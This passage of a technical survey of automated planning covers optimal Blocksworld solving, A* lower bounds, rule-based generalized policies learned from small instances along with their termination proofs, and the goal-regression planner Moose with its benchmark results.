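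Optimal planning is still possible at moderate sizes if the solver exploits deadlocks. Slaney and Thiébaux's algorithm in *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) starts with the self-obstructing blocks and computes a smallest set that covers all the deadlocks known so far. If that set is not enough to solve the instance, the algorithm looks for a missed deadlock, adds it and tries again. The hardest instances with 100 blocks have about 14 towers, because many small towers produce few deadlocks and a few tall towers produce small deadlocks.

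Slaney and Thiébaux report on their project page, *Blocks World*, that their optimal solver works well on problems with up to about 150 blocks. The hard Blocksworld instances in the 2023 learning track start at 160.

### Delivery domains

Many other planning domains involve transporting things. Helmert (2001) arranged these transportation domains in a hierarchy and studied the complexity of optimal and non-optimal planning in each. His later *Complexity results for standard benchmark domains in planning* (2003) covered the domains of the first two planning competitions. Helmert and Röger cite it for the finding that many classical domains are provably easy to solve suboptimally and hard to solve optimally.

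A simple delivery problem shows why finding the shortest plan can be hard. A truck with unlimited room starts at a depot and must bring back one package from each of n other towns. Each package takes one action to load and one to unload, and visiting all n towns and returning takes at least n + 1 drives between neighbouring towns. A plan with 3n + 1 actions exists only if some round trip visits every town once. Deciding whether a road map has such a trip is NP-complete.

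If plan length matters, the choice of policy makes more difference here than in Blocksworld. Suppose 20 towns lie along a single road with the depot at one end. A policy that fetches one package at a time takes 460 actions, while collecting all the packages on one trip to the far end and back takes only 80. The ratio grows with the number of towns, so the first policy has no constant bound like Blocksworld's factor of two.

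A better policy uses a fixed tree of roads that connects all the towns to the depot. The truck enters a branch only if packages are still waiting there, leaves once it has collected them all, and unloads at the depot. It drives each road in the tree at most once in each direction, so the plan has at most 4n actions. That is less than 4/3 of the minimum on any map. This policy is reactive because the truck's location and the remaining packages determine every step.

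Helmert and Röger discuss APX, a class of domains in which a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan within a constant factor of the shortest length. It includes Blocksworld, Gripper, two elevator domains and Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Such an algorithm doesn't by itself provide a reactive policy, because replanning in every state may cause loops when the plans are longer than necessary. But a bounded loss of plan quality is a realistic aim in these domains.

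In the thesis *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, Helmert points out that there is no reason to accept long plans where optimal ones are as easy to find as any others. Gripper is such a domain, and its four-rule policy produces optimal plans when the number of balls is even.

### What it costs to prove that a plan is shortest

The obvious alternative to a policy is to find the shortest plan using A* with a very good heuristic. But Helmert and Röger showed that in Gripper, A* must expand about half the state space even when the heuristic is too low by only one action, and their results carry over to Blocksworld and to delivery.

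Their Blocksworld example is the instance in the table above that moves the top block of a tower to the bottom. With ten blocks, A* must expand at least 17,045 states even if its heuristic is only one action too low. With fifteen blocks, the number is 103,071,652. For n blocks, the formula is

4 · (B₀ + B₁ + … + Bₙ₋₃) + 3 · Bₙ₋₂ + 1

where the Bell number Bₖ is the number of ways to divide k objects into groups. Bell numbers appear because the blocks that have to step aside can wait in any grouping of temporary piles. In the ten-block case there are eight such blocks and 4,140 groupings, and every grouping is part of some shortest plan.

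The two-rule policy solves the same instance in 18 moves, which is optimal. Counting deadlocks even proves that it is optimal: ten blocks are misplaced, and eight of them obstruct themselves. A* with a general heuristic has no access to this argument and has to rule out the alternatives state by state. McCarthy's rules would help it, since one of them is that a block that cannot go to its final position might as well go to the table. This leaves only one of the 4,140 groupings. (Moose, a system covered later, learns rules that prune an optimal search.)

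The effect is even stronger in an elevator domain. Ten passengers wait on ten different floors and all want to go to the bottom floor, where the elevator starts. Collecting everyone and then going down takes 22 actions, and no plan is shorter. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by four actions, A* must expand at least 638,286 of the 649,539 states. Helmert and Röger also measured standard competition instances. In one Logistics instance with a shortest plan of 44 actions, A* must expand at least 17,617 states when the error is one action and 1,173,096 when it is four.

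These lower bounds apply to searches that rely only on expanding states and on an admissible heuristic. A perfect heuristic would remove the problem, because an agent could always step to a state closer to the goal and would hardly need to search. The merge-and-shrink technique can compute one in polynomial time for some domains where optimal planning is easy, according to a 2011 workshop paper (*HDIP proceedings*). But for those domains from the first four planning competitions where optimal planning is NP-hard, Helmert and Röger report that even a heuristic with a constant error cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP. This limit applies to fast learned heuristics as well as to fast learned policies.

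### When a shorter plan is worth the search

In domains like this, a policy produces somewhat longer plans but needs far less computation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long each move takes. If the two-rule policy produces a plan of 180 moves for 100 blocks, the shortest plan would have about 148, assuming the average ratio of 1.22. For a robot that needs ten seconds per move, the shorter plan saves a little over five minutes, so an optimal solver is worth running if it takes less time than that. If moves take almost no time, the policy is the better choice at almost any problem size.

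A compromise is to take the policy's plan and shorten it. Ambite and Knoblock tested this on 350 random Blocksworld instances with 3 to 100 blocks. Their planner started from the plan produced by the simple unstacking method and repeatedly applied two rewriting rules. It solved every instance, and its plans were about as short as the estimated optimum. IPP, a planner that searches for plans with the fewest parallel time steps, solved no instance with more than 20 blocks within 1,000 seconds. Its plans also contained more actions than necessary, because it minimises time steps rather than actions.

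## Policies as learned rules whose termination can be proved

People who understood the domain wrote the two-rule Blocksworld policy. A program can also learn such rules from small instances, if it has a suitable language for writing them. The learned policies are often short enough for a person to read and check. Sometimes the form of the rules is enough to prove that the policy terminates.

### Rules that select transitions

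The rules refer to features, which are functions that have a value in every state of every instance. A Boolean feature is true or false, such as whether a gripper holds a block. A numerical feature is a non-negative whole number, such as the number of misplaced blocks or the distance to the nearest package. Because the features are defined for every instance, the same rules can be applied to five blocks or five hundred.

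Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, write each rule as a condition and an effect. The condition can test whether a Boolean feature is true and whether a numerical feature n is zero or positive, but not the exact value of n. The effect specifies how features change in the next step. n↓ means that n must fall, n↑ that it must rise, and n? that it may change in any way or stay the same. Any feature not listed in the effect must keep its value.

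A rule permits every transition that changes the features in the way it specifies, rather than naming an action. Suppose that d is the distance from a truck to a package on an open grid, and the rule is {d > 0} → {d↓}. If the package is two cells to the right and one cell up, d is 3. The rule permits moving right or up, since either move lowers d to 2, but not moving left or down, since either raises d to 4.

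The condition on unmentioned features is easy to overlook. Suppose the truck must then take the package to a target cell, and the policy has a second feature t for the distance to that cell. The rule {d > 0} → {d↓} permits only moves that leave t unchanged. But on an open grid, every move changes the distance to any fixed cell, so the rule permits no moves. The correct rule is {d > 0} → {d↓, t?}, which allows t to change.

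### Building features from predicates

The learner uses a grammar to generate features from the domain's predicates. A one-argument predicate, such as "clear", gives a set of objects, and a two-argument predicate, such as "on", gives a set of pairs. The grammar can intersect sets, take complements, follow a relation backwards or repeatedly, and collect all objects related to some member of a set. It also includes a goal version of each predicate, which contains the facts the goal requires, so that features can compare the current state with the goal.

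For example, following "on" repeatedly gives the relation "above". The objects above block x form a set, and the size of that set is a numerical feature. A feature's complexity is the number of symbols in its expression, which is four in this case. Distance features measure the shortest path between two sets along a relation.

| Domain | What the expression describes | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Objects that are directly or indirectly on x | Number of blocks above x |
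| Blocksworld | Objects for which "on" differs from the goal's "on" | Number of blocks not on their target |
| Gripper | Objects for which "at" differs from the goal's "at" | Number of balls not yet in room B |
| Reward grid | Shortest path over unblocked cells from the agent to a reward | Distance to the nearest reward |

The learner generates all features up to a complexity limit and drops any that have the same values as an earlier one on all the training states. With a limit of 8 (9 in one domain), Francès and colleagues obtained between 188 and 1,896 features per domain. Their grammar handles only predicates with at most two arguments.

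### Collecting every reward on a grid

In one of their test domains, an agent moves between the unblocked cells of a grid and has to pick up every reward. Let r be the number of rewards left and d the distance to the nearest one. Geffner and Bonet give the policy as two rules:

1. {r > 0, d > 0} → {d↓}
2. {r > 0, d = 0} → {r↓, d?}

The agent walks towards the nearest reward, picks it up and repeats. This works on a grid of any size if the agent can reach every reward from its starting cell:

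- The policy is safe because the agent can always walk back the way it came, and picking up a reward never blocks a path.
- It is closed because, as long as a reward remains, the agent is either on one and can pick it up, or can take the next step of a shortest path to the nearest one.
- It is acyclic because every step either lowers r, or lowers d and leaves r unchanged. The distance can rise again only when r falls, which happens once per reward.

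On a grid with N unblocked cells, collecting each reward takes at most N − 1 moves and one pick-up, so a run that collects r rewards has at most r · N steps.

The plans are not always the shortest. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with one reward one cell to its right, another two cells to its left and a third five cells to its right. The policy collects them in that order and walks 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 cells, whereas going left first takes nine.

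### Learning as a constraint problem

Francès and colleagues learned essentially this policy from a single five-by-five grid in two seconds. Their program lists every reachable state and transition of the training instances, then decides which transitions count as "good" and which features to use. Its choices must satisfy six constraints:

1. Every solvable state that is not a goal has at least one good transition.
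2. Every solvable state has exactly one distance label, which lies between the length of a shortest plan from that state and twice that length.
3. Every good transition leads to a state with a lower label.
4. The chosen features distinguish goal states from other states.
5. No good transition leads from a solvable state to a dead end.
6. If one transition is good and another is not, at least one chosen feature changes differently across the two.

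The sixth constraint makes it possible to turn the good transitions into rules. Each rule's condition records which chosen features are true or positive before the step, and its effect records how they change. If the features did not distinguish a good transition from a bad one, a rule that permitted the good one would also permit the bad one.

A weighted Max-SAT solver, a program that handles weighted logical constraints, looks for the solution with the lowest total feature complexity. This problem is at least as hard as 3SAT in the worst case, but the solver runs only once, on small instances. Francès and colleagues proved that a solution exists exactly when some policy over the available features distinguishes goals from other states and solves the training instances from every solvable state. The learner needs no example plans, so it can choose behaviour that its features can describe.

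| Domain | Training instances | Size of the largest | Features | Rules | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear one block | 1 | 5 blocks | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stack one block on another | 1 | 5 blocks | 5 | 7 | 33 |
| Gripper | 1 | 4 balls | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Collect rewards | 1 | 5 × 5 grid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deliver packages on a grid | 2 | 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 6 | 3,071 |
| Visit every cell | 1 | 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 1 | 3 |
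| Spanner | 3 | 6 locations, 10 spanners | 3 | 2 | 32 |
| Miconic | 2 | 4 passengers, 7 floors | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Blocksworld | 2 | 5 blocks | 3 | 1 | 80 |

One to three small training instances were enough in all nine domains, and the policies solved much larger test instances, including 100 Blocksworld instances with 10 to 30 blocks. However, the researchers chose the training instances themselves. The instances had to be large enough to prevent overfitting but small enough for the program to list every state. The choice needed more care in domains with dead ends or where instances of the same size can have different layouts.

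The theorem guarantees success only on the training instances. The preference for simple features suggests, but does not prove, that the policy will also work on other instances.

This preference can also make plans longer. The second and third constraints ensure that no run on a training instance is more than twice as long as a shortest plan, but within that limit the solver chooses a policy only by the complexity of its features. In Gripper it found a policy that carries one ball at a time. With sixteen balls the robot needs 63 steps, whereas the policy from the first section needs 47. To fill both grippers before moving, the policy would have to distinguish between holding one ball and holding two, which the three chosen features can't do.

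The Blocksworld policy has only one rule. The rule's four alternative effects together amount to the two-rule policy of the previous section, so the same factor-of-two bound applies.

### Checking a learned policy by hand

Because the policies are short, Francès and colleagues could examine each one for instances of every size. They first showed that the policy permits a step in every solvable non-goal state. Then they looked for an ordered list of numbers in which every step changes at least one number and lowers the first one it changes. For the reward policy, the list is (r, d). In a domain without dead ends, a policy that meets both conditions is correct.

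Spanner is the only one of the nine domains with dead ends, and the argument given for it is only informal. The policy never lets the agent leave a location where a spanner is lying, so the agent never misses one that it needs. The argument that the policy terminates uses the number of missed spanners, the number of loose nuts and the distance to the nuts, but none of these changes when the agent picks up a spanner. Adding the number of objects that the agent is not holding fixes the argument, since every pick-up lowers that number. The policy is correct, but the gap in the argument shows that hand proofs need checking too.

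The Spanner policy terminates only because of which actions the domain allows. One of its rules applies when the agent's location is empty, and permits any step that leaves the number of loose nuts and the number of objects not held unchanged. In Spanner, walking forwards is the only such step. If the domain also had an action that did nothing, the rule would let the agent stand still forever.

### Termination from the form of the rules

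Other policies always stop, regardless of the domain. Consider two rules for clearing a block x, where H means that the gripper holds a block and n is the number of blocks above x:

1. {not H, n > 0} → {H, n↓}
2. {H} → {not H}

The gripper alternates between picking up and putting down. Each pick-up lowers n and neither rule raises it, so the run must end. This argument doesn't depend on what H or n mean. It would fail if the second rule were {H} → {not H, n?}, because the agent could then put the block back on the tower and pick it up again.

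A policy is *structurally terminating* if the way its features change rules out an infinite run, assuming only that each feature has a lowest and highest value in any given instance. Bonet and Geffner stress that the property depends on neither the domain nor the meaning of the features, so a single check covers every instance.

The standard check is Sieve, an algorithm that Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2011 and that *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes in detail. It builds a graph with one node for each combination of feature values, recording only whether each number is zero or positive, and an edge for each change that a rule permits. Within each group of nodes that can all reach one another, it looks for a feature that some edges lower and none raise. A run cannot keep using the edges that lower it forever, so Sieve removes them and repeats the process. If no cycles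 remain, the policy terminates. The graph can have 2ⁿ nodes for n features, so the check can be slow when there are many features.

*Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) points out that Sieve gives an exact answer only if the rules don't specify the size of each change. If the sizes are fixed, Sieve may reject a policy that does terminate. For example, a loop that lowers n by two and then raises it by one must stop eventually, but Sieve uses only the fact that n goes both down and up.

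Bonet and Geffner introduced a faster and somewhat stricter test in 2025. They call a feature monotone if no rule raises it or no rule lowers it. A monotone feature can change only finitely many times. One feature is monotone *given* another if it can change in only one direction while the other stays constant, though the direction may depend on whether the other is zero or positive. A policy is 1-stratified if every rule is certain to change at least one feature and the features can be ordered so that each is either monotone or monotone given an earlier one.

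Their example is a policy for Gripper, where A means that the robot is in room A, n is the number of balls lying in room A, and m is the number of balls in the grippers:

1. {n > 0} → {n↓, m?}
2. {m > 0} → {m↓}
3. {A, m > 0} → {not A}
4. {not A, m = 0} → {A}

| Feature | Why it must stop changing |
|---|---|
| n | Rule 1 lowers it, and no rule raises it. |
| m | Once n has stopped changing, only rule 2 can change m, and it lowers it. |
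| A | Once m has stopped changing, it is either zero, so that only rule 4 can change A, or positive, so that only rule 3 can. |

Every rule must change a feature, and eventually no feature can change, so the run ends. With sixteen balls, the run takes between 47 and 63 steps, because the rules let the robot leave room A with either one ball or two.

Testing whether a policy is 1-stratified takes time polynomial in its size. The reward policy passes, and so does the learned Blocksworld policy, which Francès and colleagues had analysed by hand. Their Spanner policy fails because one of its rules may not change anything. Some terminating policies fail even when the test allows a feature to depend on several earlier ones.

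*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* proves that structural termination limits every run of a policy to a length polynomial in the number of objects. Roughly, a run can never return to the same combination of feature values, because the rules would then permit the same sequence of changes forever. A policy has a fixed number of features, each with only polynomially many values, so the number of combinations is also polynomial.

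A structurally terminating policy therefore cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi, because the plans are exponentially long, and it cannot solve all of Sokoban unless NP = PSPACE. However, a structurally terminating policy that is known to solve every solvable instance of a domain can also be used to identify the unsolvable ones, as the second section explained for policies with a bounded number of steps.

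### Learning from a planner's examples

The Max-SAT method needs the complete state space of every training instance, so it only works on very small instances. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method starts from example plans instead. A policy that imitates such plans can get caught in a loop (see the second section). Their learner avoids this by considering only 1-stratified policies.

A planner solves a training instance, and every step of its plan counts as good. The learner then has to choose features that meet three kinds of requirement:

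- At least one chosen feature changes in each good step.
- At least one changes differently in each good step than in each known bad step.
- At least one distinguishes each goal state in the examples from each other state, by being zero or false in one and not in the other.

For each requirement, the learner must choose at least one feature from a corresponding set. In Gripper, for example, picking up a ball changes the number of balls held and the number in room A, while moving changes whether the robot is in room A. Choosing features that satisfy every requirement is a hitting-set problem. Finding the solution with the lowest total complexity is NP-hard, so the learner works greedily. It repeatedly adds the feature that satisfies the most remaining requirements relative to its complexity, along with any features needed to keep the policy 1-stratified.

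The learner converts the good steps into rules over the chosen features and runs the resulting policy on the training instances. If the policy stops before the goal, the planner supplies a next step, which becomes another good example. If the policy reaches a dead end, the step that led there becomes a bad example. The learner then chooses its features again. In Spanner, the learner needed only one bad example.

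This method can handle instances with millions of states and choose from hundreds of thousands of features. But unlike the Max-SAT method, it is not guaranteed to find a policy when its features can express one. For instance, it ran out of time on a version of Blocksworld without a gripper, although the Max-SAT method had learned a one-rule policy for a similar version in 80 seconds.

### Where it succeeded and failed

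Bonet and Geffner tried 34 domains, some of them simplified, and found policies that solved all the training instances in 20. In 14 of these, the final policy was based on a single example plan, sometimes with extra steps from the planner. They then tested many of the policies on larger instances:

| Domain | Features | Rules | Training time (s) | Larger instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 4 | 8 | 100% |
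| Childsnack | 6 | 8 | 36 | 41.7% |
| Ferry | 4 | 5 | 39 | 100% |
| Miconic | 4 | 5 | 503 | 100% |
| Blocksworld with a gripper | 7 | 24 | 12,864 | 100%, with some search |
| Logistics with one package | 7 | 16 | 16,137 | 100% |
| Sokoban with one box, 7 × 7 grid | 15 | 50 | 28,197 | No result reported |

In these tests, a small search took over whenever the policy had no permitted step. The Blocksworld policy required this search on some instances with 20 to 45 blocks, so it was not closed at those sizes. In ten of the fourteen domains with larger tests, the policies solved every instance without any search.

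The Sokoban result is much weaker than the others. The policy took nearly eight hours to train and solves the eight training instances, but Bonet and Geffner call it highly overfit. A 7 × 7 grid has at most 49 · 48 = 2,352 arrangements of one agent and one box, so even a simple search could examine all of them almost immediately.

The learner found no policy in the other 14 domains. These include Driverlog, where drivers have to walk to trucks before delivering packages, and the full version of Logistics.

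| Domain | Features available | Why learning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 190,064 | No feature changed in one of the good steps |
| Logistics | 51,418 | No feature changed in one of the good steps |
| Driverlog | 172,818 | No feature changed in one of the good steps |
| Satellite | 171,475 | The 12-hour time limit ran out |

If no available feature changes in a good step, the learner cannot produce a rule that is certain to make progress there. This caused 11 of the 14 failures, and the other three were timeouts. Bonet and Geffner believe that more complex features from the same grammar would usually not help, because the necessary features lie outside C2, first-order logic restricted to two variables and counting quantifiers. Standard graph neural networks are subject to the same limit.

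Later results show that structural termination was not the obstacle. In October 2026, *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* reported structurally terminating policies that solve every test instance in all four of these domains. A language model wrote them in a richer rule language, which allows features over predicates with any number of arguments. When the researchers removed these features, the policy for Rovers needed search. The richer policies also store selected objects between steps, so their choices depend on more than the current state and goal.

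### What is proved and what is only checked

A policy from the 2025 method terminates by construction on every instance, whatever its size. Safety and closure are not guaranteed. The learner checks them by running the policy on the training instances, and it treats a state as a dead end if its planner finds no plan from there. For larger instances, someone has to prove both properties for each policy, as Francès and colleagues did in their domains without dead ends. Otherwise the only evidence comes from tests. For example, the Childsnack policy terminates on every instance but solved fewer than half of the larger ones.

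Safety and closure are harder to prove because they depend on which instances can occur. The Spanner policy needs a corridor without loops and at least as many spanners as nuts. Neither condition appears in the domain's predicates or action schemas, so a proof must assume both.

Computers can now check such proofs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote down the conditions on valid instances for 13 domains. They then asked a language model to write a planning program for each domain and prove that it solves every valid instance, whatever its size. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 domains, including Logistics, Rovers, Satellite and Spanner. These programs output a whole plan at once and are not rule policies. In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved all the easy and medium instances from the 2023 competition,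 but the language model could not prove that it always works.

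## Moose, which learns rules by solving one goal at a time

The learners in the previous section build their rules from a pool of features, and Bonet and Geffner's learner usually failed because no feature changed in one of the good steps. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes Moose, a planner that learns rules without such a pool. It plans for one goal fact at a time, works out which facts each plan needed, and turns them into rules.

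### Fetching a cake

Moose relies on goal regression, which works backwards from a goal through an action to the facts that must hold before it. If g is a set of wanted facts and a is an action, then

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

This removes from g the facts that the action makes true and adds the action's preconditions. It is allowed only if the action makes at least one fact in g true and makes no fact in g false.

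In the paper's example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. The robot can move between any two places in one action and can hold one object at a time. The only shortest plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go back and put it down.

Moose works backward from the goal, starting with the last action. Putting the cake down in the kitchen achieves the goal, and it requires the robot to be in the kitchen and to hold the cake. These two facts replace the goal. The action before that moves the robot from the backyard to the kitchen, so before it the robot must be in the backyard instead of the kitchen, and must still be holding the cake.

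Regression starts from the goal and adds only the preconditions of actions. None of the four actions has a precondition about the dog, so a rule learned from this plan includes no condition about the dog, even though it is in the kitchen throughout. The rule therefore also applies in a house with no dog, or with a thousand other objects.

Finally, Moose replaces the objects with variables. The plan has four actions, so it produces four rules, each with a rank equal to the number of actions left:

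| Rank | What must hold now | Goal not yet achieved | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot at A, holding x | x at A | Put x down |
| 2 | Robot at B, holding x | x at A | Move to A, put x down |
| 3 | Robot and x at B, hand free | x at A | Pick up x, move to A, put x down |
| 4 | Robot at A, x at B, hand free | x at A | Move to B, pick up x, move to A, put x down |

In any state where the listed facts hold, the actions achieve the goal fact in the third column, but they may undo a different goal fact.

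*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) mentions another use of regression, execution monitoring, in which an agent checks whether the rest of its plan can still reach the goal.

### Learning and running a program

Most instances have several goal facts. For each training instance, Moose does the following:

1. Put the goal facts in a random order.
2. Find a shortest plan for the first fact, ignoring the others.
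3. Regress that fact through the plan and store a rule for each action.
4. Carry out the plan, then continue with the next goal fact from the resulting state.

Moose skips any fact that cannot be achieved from the current state. By default, it repeats the procedure with up to three different orders per instance.

To solve a new instance, Moose looks for the lowest-ranked rule that matches the current state and a goal fact that is not yet true. It carries out all the rule's actions and then looks again. Moose treats the state as a database and each rule as a query, so it can use standard database software to find matches quickly. It reports failure if no rule matches or if it detects a cycle.

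This is slightly more than a reactive policy, because Moose carries out several actions without reconsidering and has to remember earlier states to detect cycles. The difference is small in the cake example, where the third rule applies after the first action of the fourth rule and recommends the same remaining actions.

An earlier system, *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022), searched for whole policies instead. It represented a policy as an ordered list of rules and scored each candidate by using it to guide a planner on the training instances. Yang and colleagues argued that comparing a policy with example plans can be very misleading, because a planner may achieve the goals in a different order from a good policy. Moose is less exposed to this problem because each of its plans is for a single goal fact.

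### When one goal at a time is enough

An instance has *true goal independence* if a greedy procedure ends with all the goal facts true, whatever order it takes them in. The procedure takes each fact in turn, finds any shortest plan for it from the current state, and carries out that plan.

*Serialisable* goal independence requires at least one order to work. *Optimal* goal independence requires an order, and a choice of shortest plan for each fact, that together form a shortest plan for the whole instance.

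Sussman's anomaly, the Blocksworld instance where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, has none of these properties, because an agent that completes either goal first has to undo it. If the goal also requires C to be on the table, one order works. The agent puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which takes the optimal three moves. The instance now has serialisable and optimal goal independence, but not true goal independence, because starting with A on B still fails.

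The complexity of deciding whether a plan exists depends on the kind of independence and on how hard it is to plan for a single fact:

| Goal independence | In general | If each single-fact plan takes polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| True (every order works) | PSPACE-complete | In P |
| Serialisable (some order works) | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Optimal (some order gives a shortest plan) | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

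The middle column shows that independence alone does not make planning easier. An instance with only one goal fact automatically has all three properties, but it can still be very hard. The sliding puzzle Rush Hour, for example, is PSPACE-hard even though its only goal is to get one car out of a jam.

If a plan for each single goal fact can be found in polynomial time and the goal facts can be achieved in any order, the planner can choose any order and run the greedy procedure once. With n goal facts, it solves n polynomial-time problems, so planning is in P.

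If only some orders work, the planner has to find one of them, and ten goal facts have 3,628,800 possible orders. Checking a given order is easy, so the problem of finding one that works is in NP. Chen and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard by reducing from the problem of finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. In the planning version, the goal is to have visited every point, and the agent can never return to one.

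Suppose the agent starts at point a, and the links are a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. The only path that visits every point is a, b, c, d. If the agent tries to visit c first, it goes there directly and can then reach b or d but not both. Each single-fact plan is a shortest path, which is easy to find, so all the difficulty is in choosing the order of the goals.

Lipovetzky and Geffner showed in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many benchmark domains are solvable in low polynomial time if the goal is a single fact, so planning for one fact at a time may be easy in practice.

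### What the completeness theorem promises

Moose's guarantee requires true goal independence and a fixed bound C on the length of the shortest plan for any single goal fact. Under these conditions, some finite set of training instances is enough for Moose to learn a program that solves every solvable instance of the domain and reports failure on every unsolvable one.

The proof works because a plan with at most C actions can involve only a limited number of objects. If two plans that differ only in the names of their objects count as the same, there are finitely many plans, and a finite training set can include them all.

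The theorem does not guarantee that any particular training set is sufficient. For example, the training set that produced the four cake rules is not. If the robot starts in the bedroom with its hand free, no rule matches, because the robot isn't holding the cake and is at neither the cake's location nor its destination. Adding a training instance in which the robot starts in a third location fixes this, but nothing in the first instance shows that another is needed.

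The number of training instances that the proof allows for is also too large to be a practical guide. For the cake domain, the formula gives about 130 billion if deliveries take at most four actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a learner should eventually choose its own training instances.

The bound C also excludes domains in which an agent has to find a route. If a truck drives along 30 roads to reach a package, the rule includes every place on the way and applies only to maps that contain a route of that length. No finite set of such rules covers every map. Similarly, a Blocksworld agent may have to remove any number of blocks before it can move the one it needs. The features in the previous section can handle these cases because they can measure a distance or count the blocks above a given block. However, those features are restricted to C2, whereas Moose's rules can refer to any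 number of objects at once.

### How often goals are independent

Chen and colleagues tested the greedy procedure on 38 domains from planning competitions between 1998 and 2023. For each instance, they chose one random order of the goal facts and gave an optimal planner two hours. The procedure returned 1,184 outputs, and 590 of them were valid plans. In 13 domains, every output was valid.

This is only a rough measure of how common true goal independence is:

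- One successful order does not show that every order works.
- The 13 domains include some where most instances ran out of time or memory. In Transport, for example, the procedure returned an output for only 26 of 70 instances.
- Miconic alone accounts for 150 of the 590 valid plans. Without it, the share of valid outputs falls from 50% to 43%.

In Blocksworld, none of the 35 outputs was valid, and in Sokoban, 2 of 50 were. In Rovers and Transport, the obstacle is that routes can be arbitrarily long. Interference between goals does not seem to be the obstacle there, because all the outputs were valid.

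### Comparison with LAMA

The main experiment used eight domains with 90 test instances each. The researchers removed path-finding from Rovers and Transport, so the results don't show that Moose can solve the original versions. They repeated training five times for each domain and gave both planners 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per test instance.

On average, Moose solved 719.6 of the 720 instances, while LAMA solved 558. Moose's only failures were in Logistics, where two of the five trained programs each missed one instance. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* gives the results by domain:

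| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in tests | Rules | Training time (s) | LAMA's coverage (of 90) | Better plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 27 | 853 | 167 | 202 | 49 | Moose |
| Ferry | 8 | 1,461 | 5 | 9 | 69 | Moose |
| Gripper | 5 | 48,500 | 4 | 10 | 65 | LAMA |
| Logistics | 29 | 1,260 | 90 | 71 | 77 | LAMA |
| Miconic | 11 | 1,950 | 11 | 12 | 77 | Moose |
| Rovers (no path-finding) | 36 | 596 | 88 | 534 | 66 | Moose |
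| Satellite | 43 | 402 | 13 | 514 | 89 | LAMA |
| Transport (no path-finding) | 17 | 354 | 5 | 21 | 66 | Moose |

Training took less than nine minutes in every domain. By the break-even formula, avoiding a single LAMA run that would use its full 30 minutes is enough to make up for the training time. The same experiments included a program that learns to split an instance into subproblems that a small search can solve. This program learned nothing in Barman, Logistics or Rovers within 12 hours, and its best version solved an average of 282.6 of the 720 instances.

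Moose solved every test instance in Barman and Satellite, although only 41% and 50% of the outputs in the greedy test were valid in those domains. It probably succeeded because it can return to a goal that it has undone. In Satellite, for example, taking an image may turn a satellite away from its required final direction, but Moose can then turn it back.

With the right rules, this persistence lets Moose solve even Sussman's anomaly. Moose would put B on C first, because this takes only one move. It would then take three moves to get A onto B, two to get B back onto C, and one to put A on top, for a total of seven. The shortest plan has three moves. On other problems, the same behaviour could make Moose repeat a state and fail. In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues list termination as an open problem and suggest checking it with Sieve.

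Moose's plans in Gripper are longer because its rules have the robot carry one ball at a time, like the learned Gripper policy in the previous section. This takes about four actions per ball instead of three.

The researchers reduced this loss by planning for two goal facts at a time and regressing both together. Moose's total plan length in Gripper fell from 70,800 to 53,100 actions, the expected ratio of four to three. Plans also became 1% to 17.5% shorter in six other domains, but 2% longer in Barman. Planning for three facts at a time made little further difference.

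The drawback of using larger groups of facts is a much larger set of rules. In Rovers, the number of rules grew from 88 with single facts to 2,450 with pairs and 8,481 with triples. More rules require more database queries, and in some domains each increase in group size made Moose more than ten times slower.

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to robots. Regressed rules choose the high-level actions, and a neural network carries them out. When physical execution was left out, the rules solved instances with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute.

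### Using the rules to prune an optimal search

The same rules can speed up a search for shortest plans. Moose gives every action an extra precondition, which holds only if some rule that currently applies has that action as its first step towards an unachieved goal. In the cake example, the robot could start by picking up the dog, but no applicable rule starts that way, so the search never tries it.

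The pruned search ignores the ranks, so it can try actions that the policy would not take. In Gripper, once the robot holds one ball, one rule recommends moving and another recommends picking up a second ball. The policy always moves, but the search can try both and find that carrying two balls per trip is better.

Older planners such as TLPlan and TALplanner also pruned their searches, but they used handwritten formulas, according to *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*. Moose learns its rules and expresses them as axioms, which define new facts in terms of existing ones. Any optimal planner that supports axioms can use them without modification.

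Chen and colleagues tested the planner SymK on 240 instances, 30 from each of the eight domains. With the learned rules, it solved 182.8 on average, compared with 154 without them. Scorpion, the best single optimal planner in the 2023 competition, solved 140.

Most of the improvement came from Barman, where the rules raised SymK's coverage from 12 to 24.6, and Ferry, where they raised it from 18 to 30. Coverage fell from 30 to 27 in Gripper, presumably because checking the rules took more time than they saved in search. Scorpion, which uses no learned rules, solved more instances than Moose in Logistics, Satellite and Transport.

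All the plans that the pruned search found in these tests were optimal. But pruning can remove every shortest plan, and the planner cannot detect this because it only proves that its plan is the shortest one using actions that the rules allow. Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some shortest plan survives if the domain has both true and optimal goal independence, single-fact plans have bounded length, and the training set is large enough.

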